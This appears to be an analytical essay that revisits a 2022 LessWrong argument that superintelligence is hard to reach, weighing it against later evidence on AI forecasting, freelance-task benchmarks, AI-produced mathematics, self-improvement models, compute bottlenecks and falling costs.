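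Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without escaping human control. They think the important quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that AI should be compared with people who use AI. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's (2025) summary, they also note that electricity took decades to reshape manufacturing. They make the testable prediction that AI will probably not become meaningfully better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at mass persuasion.

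### Forecasting against the best people

The prediction about forecasting is close to failing. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. They had won by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Scored individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every program.

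The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that they were close. He also reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own test.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions on forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, "soon-to-be falsified" is the fairer description, because they predicted that AI would not clearly surpass people, and so far it has only matched them.

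A draw could mean that the programs are passing through the human level on their way up, or that both sides are near the limit of what anyone can foresee, like Tao and the undergraduate with their counting quiz. Some subjects are hard to predict by design. Sports leagues, for example, use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives "heightball", in which the tallest player wins, as an example of a predictable sport that nobody would watch. In a field that is hard to predict, a small improvement in accuracy may be most of the improvement available, and could be worth a lot to a gambler.

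There are signs that better prediction keeps bringing more power. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a forecasting startup who said their AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but founders have products to sell, and people who lost money this way are less likely to be at a conference talking about it. If the first story is true, the money grew more than 57,000-fold, which is possible because a bettor can reinvest winnings. That growth can't continue forever, since large enough bets move the market's prices until the advantage is gone.

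### Paid projects and proofs

A more direct test of DragonGod's question would measure how much paid work an AI can do. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes close by measuring how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

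If failed projects count as errors, this is a small improvement on DragonGod's scale. The failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, which is less than a quarter of a step on a scale where each step is a tenfold cut in errors. Yet the number of acceptable projects rose more than sixteenfold. Nearly all the projects fall within the first step, from 0% to 90%, which the insurance table leaves out. If AI goes on to 99% and 99.9%, the gains on this index will have to shrink, because the completion rate can't exceed 100%. Further gains would have to come from harder projects that aren't on the list, or from doing the same ones faster and more cheaply.

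The best support for the commenter's point about new bets comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, mostly during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved with the company's internal models on 20 November. djbinder recalls that a few years earlier, people were mocking language models because they couldn't reliably multiply.

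Many of these successes were cheap. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of roughly 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was mostly finding general proofs. It produced nothing worth publishing on about nine in ten problems, as one would expect if the problems' thresholds vary widely.

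Mathematics is also the field where the obstacles on Amodei's list matter least. A proof needs no laboratory, clinical trial or new data, and checking one is usually much easier than finding it. A large jump in mathematical ability therefore produces theorems almost at once, but it can take much longer to make money. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for any of OpenAI's 372 results. One of them is a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but he didn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all the papers would find uses for them, including some practical ones.

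## Whether intelligence can easily be turned into more intelligence

The AI models behind those proofs are far stronger than anything available in June 2022. At that time, DragonGod expected superintelligence to take "herculean effort" and doubted that scaling, self-improvement or a hardware overhang would easily produce it. The insurance example at least came with numbers, but DragonGod offered no model to support this doubt.

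The question goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that hardly anyone had treated Good's idea formally, and identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much each round of improvement yields. In each round, an AI can use computing power or better algorithms to do mental work, and that work can produce larger, faster or better-designed minds.

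Yudkowsky had earlier compared a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent to an investor who reinvests the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains the same amount each year, while one who reinvests it gets exponential growth. Yudkowsky expected such a mind's intelligence either to stop growing or to grow explosively, because moderate growth would require a finely balanced law of diminishing returns.

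### DragonGod's attempts to make it precise

In May 2022, a few weeks before the post, DragonGod wrote about a "hard intelligence hypothesis". They argued that a chain of AIs designing better AIs would take off only if, over some relevant range, the improvement a system can make grows more than proportionally with its intelligence. They doubted that it does, but called their doubt a strong intuition they couldn't prove. The condition is stricter than necessary, because intelligence would still grow exponentially if the improvement grew only in proportion, as with the reinvested bond.

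Another draft from 2022 defines the quantity DragonGod wanted to measure, returns on cognitive reinvestment, as the growth in capability from each agent to its successor. An agent has a fixed period to build other agents with all its resources. The most capable one it builds is its successor, which gets the same length of time to build its own. An agent that substantially rewrites itself counts as a new agent. An agent that can't build anything better than itself becomes its own successor and carries its resources into the next period.

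DragonGod started the line of agents with the least capable one that can build something smarter than itself. They assumed that every agent shares its parent's goals, though they knew this might be unrealistic. Capability grows fastest when descendants cooperate, and DragonGod wanted an upper limit on that growth to serve as a safety guarantee.

These definitions are sensible, but not much follows from them. The draft uses a symbol for capability but doesn't define a unit for it, so the curve could have almost any shape. One commenter saw only "setup and definitions and throat-clearing". Another pointed out that the returns may differ between chess, which a computer can simulate, and curing disease, which requires people or robots to run laboratory experiments.

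DragonGod replied that the definitions would sharpen their thinking, and proposed two ways to get data. One was to use the history of machine learning to estimate the returns. The other was to give subhuman agents descriptions of their own designs, let them design successors for many generations, and stop before the experiment became dangerous. DragonGod later called the framework "terrible" and said it contained a lot of "premature rigour". They also stopped treating the problem as a research priority.

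A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Evidence on recursive self improvement from current ML*, made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's paper, calling it "very spherical cow esque", after the physicists' joke about oversimplified models. The reply was that returns almost certainly vary with the level of ability, and that the important question is whether existing AI systems, or those of the next few decades, can improve themselves all the way to superintelligence.

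### Rewriting a mind that nobody wrote

On 6 April 2023, DragonGod asked LessWrong whether recursive self-improvement is relevant to deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In deep learning, a training process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until a network performs well. Yudkowsky had earlier imagined a "seed AI" that reads its own source code, finds the flaws and rewrites it. But programmers don't write a network's weights, which are very hard to read as a program. DragonGod expected AI to help train its successors instead, and jokingly called this "recursive self improvement at home". Each round would need an expensive training run, which would slow the process.

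A commenter objected that an AI's source code is the code that defines the network, collects the data and runs the training, not its weights, which are more like a compiled program. An AI could improve all of that code without understanding a single weight. This seems right, but DragonGod replied that such improvements would not gain much.

DragonGod based this on computer science. Sorting a list by comparing items has a proven minimum number of steps in the worst case, whatever the algorithm. They thought intelligence might have a similar limit, so that each equal gain in ability would always take many times more computing than the last. They also pointed to scaling laws, the measured pattern that a network's prediction error falls only slowly as its makers add computing and data. One reviewer of the draft objected that small cuts in the error at each step can produce much larger gains on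 long tasks, and the arithmetic of many-step tasks supports this.

Another reply accepted the limit for the sake of argument but said it didn't matter much in the short run. If a new method did the same job with a thousandth of the computing, the curve relating computing to intelligence would keep its shape, but the AI would have the equivalent of a thousand times more hardware. Others noted that people learn from far less data than AI does, and concluded that much better methods must be possible.

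DragonGod said they were arguing against a fast rise in intelligence, not claiming that it stops near the human level. They also allowed that the rise could be fast if computing resources grew quickly enough. This is an important exception because more efficient software has much the same effect as more hardware. They still expected going from roughly human level to strongly superhuman to take "years, and potentially decades", and thought days or weeks fanciful. Over the following year and a half, they posted about other subjects, such as whether AI systems will have coherent goals.

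### When each step is harder but takes less time

Later researchers have worked out when self-improvement speeds up despite diminishing returns. Software efficiency is how much an AI gets done with a given amount of computing. Let *r* be the number of times it doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling, so the time per doubling is multiplied by 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1).

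The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |

Returns diminish in every row, in the sense that each doubling takes more research than the last. But progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, so DragonGod's suspicion that returns diminish is not enough to rule out a runaway. Returns would have to diminish quickly enough to bring *r* below 1.

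The formula also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that moderate growth needs a finely balanced law. At *r* = 0.9, ten doublings take about 14 years, and at *r* = 1.1 they take just under 8. Progress slows in the first case and speeds up in the second, but someone living through the first few doublings might struggle to tell which was happening.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which asks whether AI could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They thought it quite possible that *r* is above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden took 1.2 as their central estimate, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range leaves open whether progress would speed up, because each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last at the bottom of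 the range and about 40% less time at the top.

The main objection is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments, much as Amodei's pilots need planes. Suppose doubling the AI workforce's output speeds up research by a factor of only 1.41, because the number of chips stays the same. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 2. If extra thinking can't replace experiments at all, progress on fixed hardware soon becomes very slow.

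Eth and Davidson answer that better researchers could choose more informative experiments and run them on a smaller scale. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing, using data on four AI companies. Labour replaces computing easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models.

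### How far brains are from the limit

The commenter who proposed the counting quiz under the June 2022 post also objected more generally that returns diminish sharply only close to physical limits. They suspected that the human brain is "a long long way" from any such limit, and added that no law of physics makes it especially hard to build something smart.

The claim about when returns diminish is wrong as a general rule. In chess, looking one move further ahead by brute force multiplies the work many times over, long before the computer reaches any limit of physics. The claim about brains is more plausible, though DragonGod disagreed with it in *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*. They argued that human dominance depends almost entirely on intelligence, so evolution should have kept raising it until further gains stopped being worthwhile.

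The replies mostly discussed what "worthwhile" means for an animal. A human brain already uses 15–20% of the body's calories, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. An individual can also benefit from other people's cleverness without needing a bigger brain. One reply added that language may be only 50,000 to 150,000 years old, which gave evolution little time to reorganise the brain around it. A data centre has none of these constraints, so the point at which more intelligence stopped being worthwhile for our ancestors is a poor guide to where it will stop being worthwhile for machines.

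Intelligence can be hard to increase and still have a lot of room to grow beyond the human level. One LessWrong writer estimated in 2026 that each tenfold increase in effective training compute, which combines hardware and better methods, adds roughly 50 IQ points, or anywhere from 25 to 100. Going from 100 to 1,000 would then take about 18 tenfold increases, and conventional chips could supply only about five before reaching a physical limit on heat. Those five would still add about 250 points. IQ has no clear meaning that far above the human range, so this is more of an illustration than a forecast. It fits both DragonGod's diminishing returns and the commenter's belief that humans are nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence.

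### What progress has cost

The fastest measured change is in the price of a given level of ability. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats an example in which the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, much faster than Roodman's average.

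Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing. That implies computing gets only about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which suggests that most of the saving came from sources other than cheaper chips, such as better software and smaller models.

This is evidence against the idea that algorithms have little room left to improve. But it measures how quickly companies can make an existing ability cheaper, while DragonGod was asking how hard it is to reach a new one. An ability can get cheaper quickly even if it was hard to reach, because a company can train a small, cheap model on the output of a large, expensive one that already has it.

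Reaching new levels has taken a great deal of money. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend about 90 times as much in a year as it did in 2023. "Herculean effort" is a fair description of this budget, though some of the money pays for serving customers rather than for research.

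The same figures weaken another argument for slow progress. A commenter on DragonGod's 2023 question thought a runaway was impossible because trying each new AI design would cost at least $2 million and finding a good one would take several thousand attempts. Five thousand attempts at that price would cost $10 billion, about as much as Anthropic now spends in three months. But training a leading model costs far more than $2 million, so companies still can't try thousands of designs at full size.

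### AI as a researcher

Because full-size attempts are expensive, it matters how well AI can choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for at most 40 hours of computing.

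The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding AI and under the same limits. The researchers then compared each model with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model got a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The multiplier is relevant to the objection about chips because it measures how far better judgement can make up for limited computing.

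The models' final scores, which measure the quality of the result regardless of the computing used, followed a quite different pattern. They improved steadily throughout, doubling about every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns within the tasks may explain part of the gap. Suppose an expert reaches 95 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that reaches 100 in 20 hours gets a multiplier of 2, although it is only five points ahead of the expert by then. Whether AI research ability is accelerating therefore depends on whether it is measured in points or hours. DragonGod raised the same problem about measuring intelligence in general.

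Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and looked for ones with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Much AI research has slower feedback and less clear results, and part of a researcher's skill is deciding which problem to work on.

People are also still involved in much of the work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment directly measured newer AI making AI research faster, but it covered only one task, and a person directed every run.

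### From measurements to forecasts

Self-improvement will run away only if each gain helps bring about the next one quickly enough. A 2.3-fold advantage doesn't show that this will happen, and nobody has measured it over several generations of AI, so forecasters rely on models. In the AI Futures Model, research effort is the quality of researchers' judgement multiplied by the number of experiments they can run, and software gets harder to improve as it gets better.

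When Jaffe and Sherburn put their 3-month trend into that model, the chance that improving judgement alone would set off a runaway rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that their eight tasks represent research at the leading companies, and that a trend less than a year old will continue.
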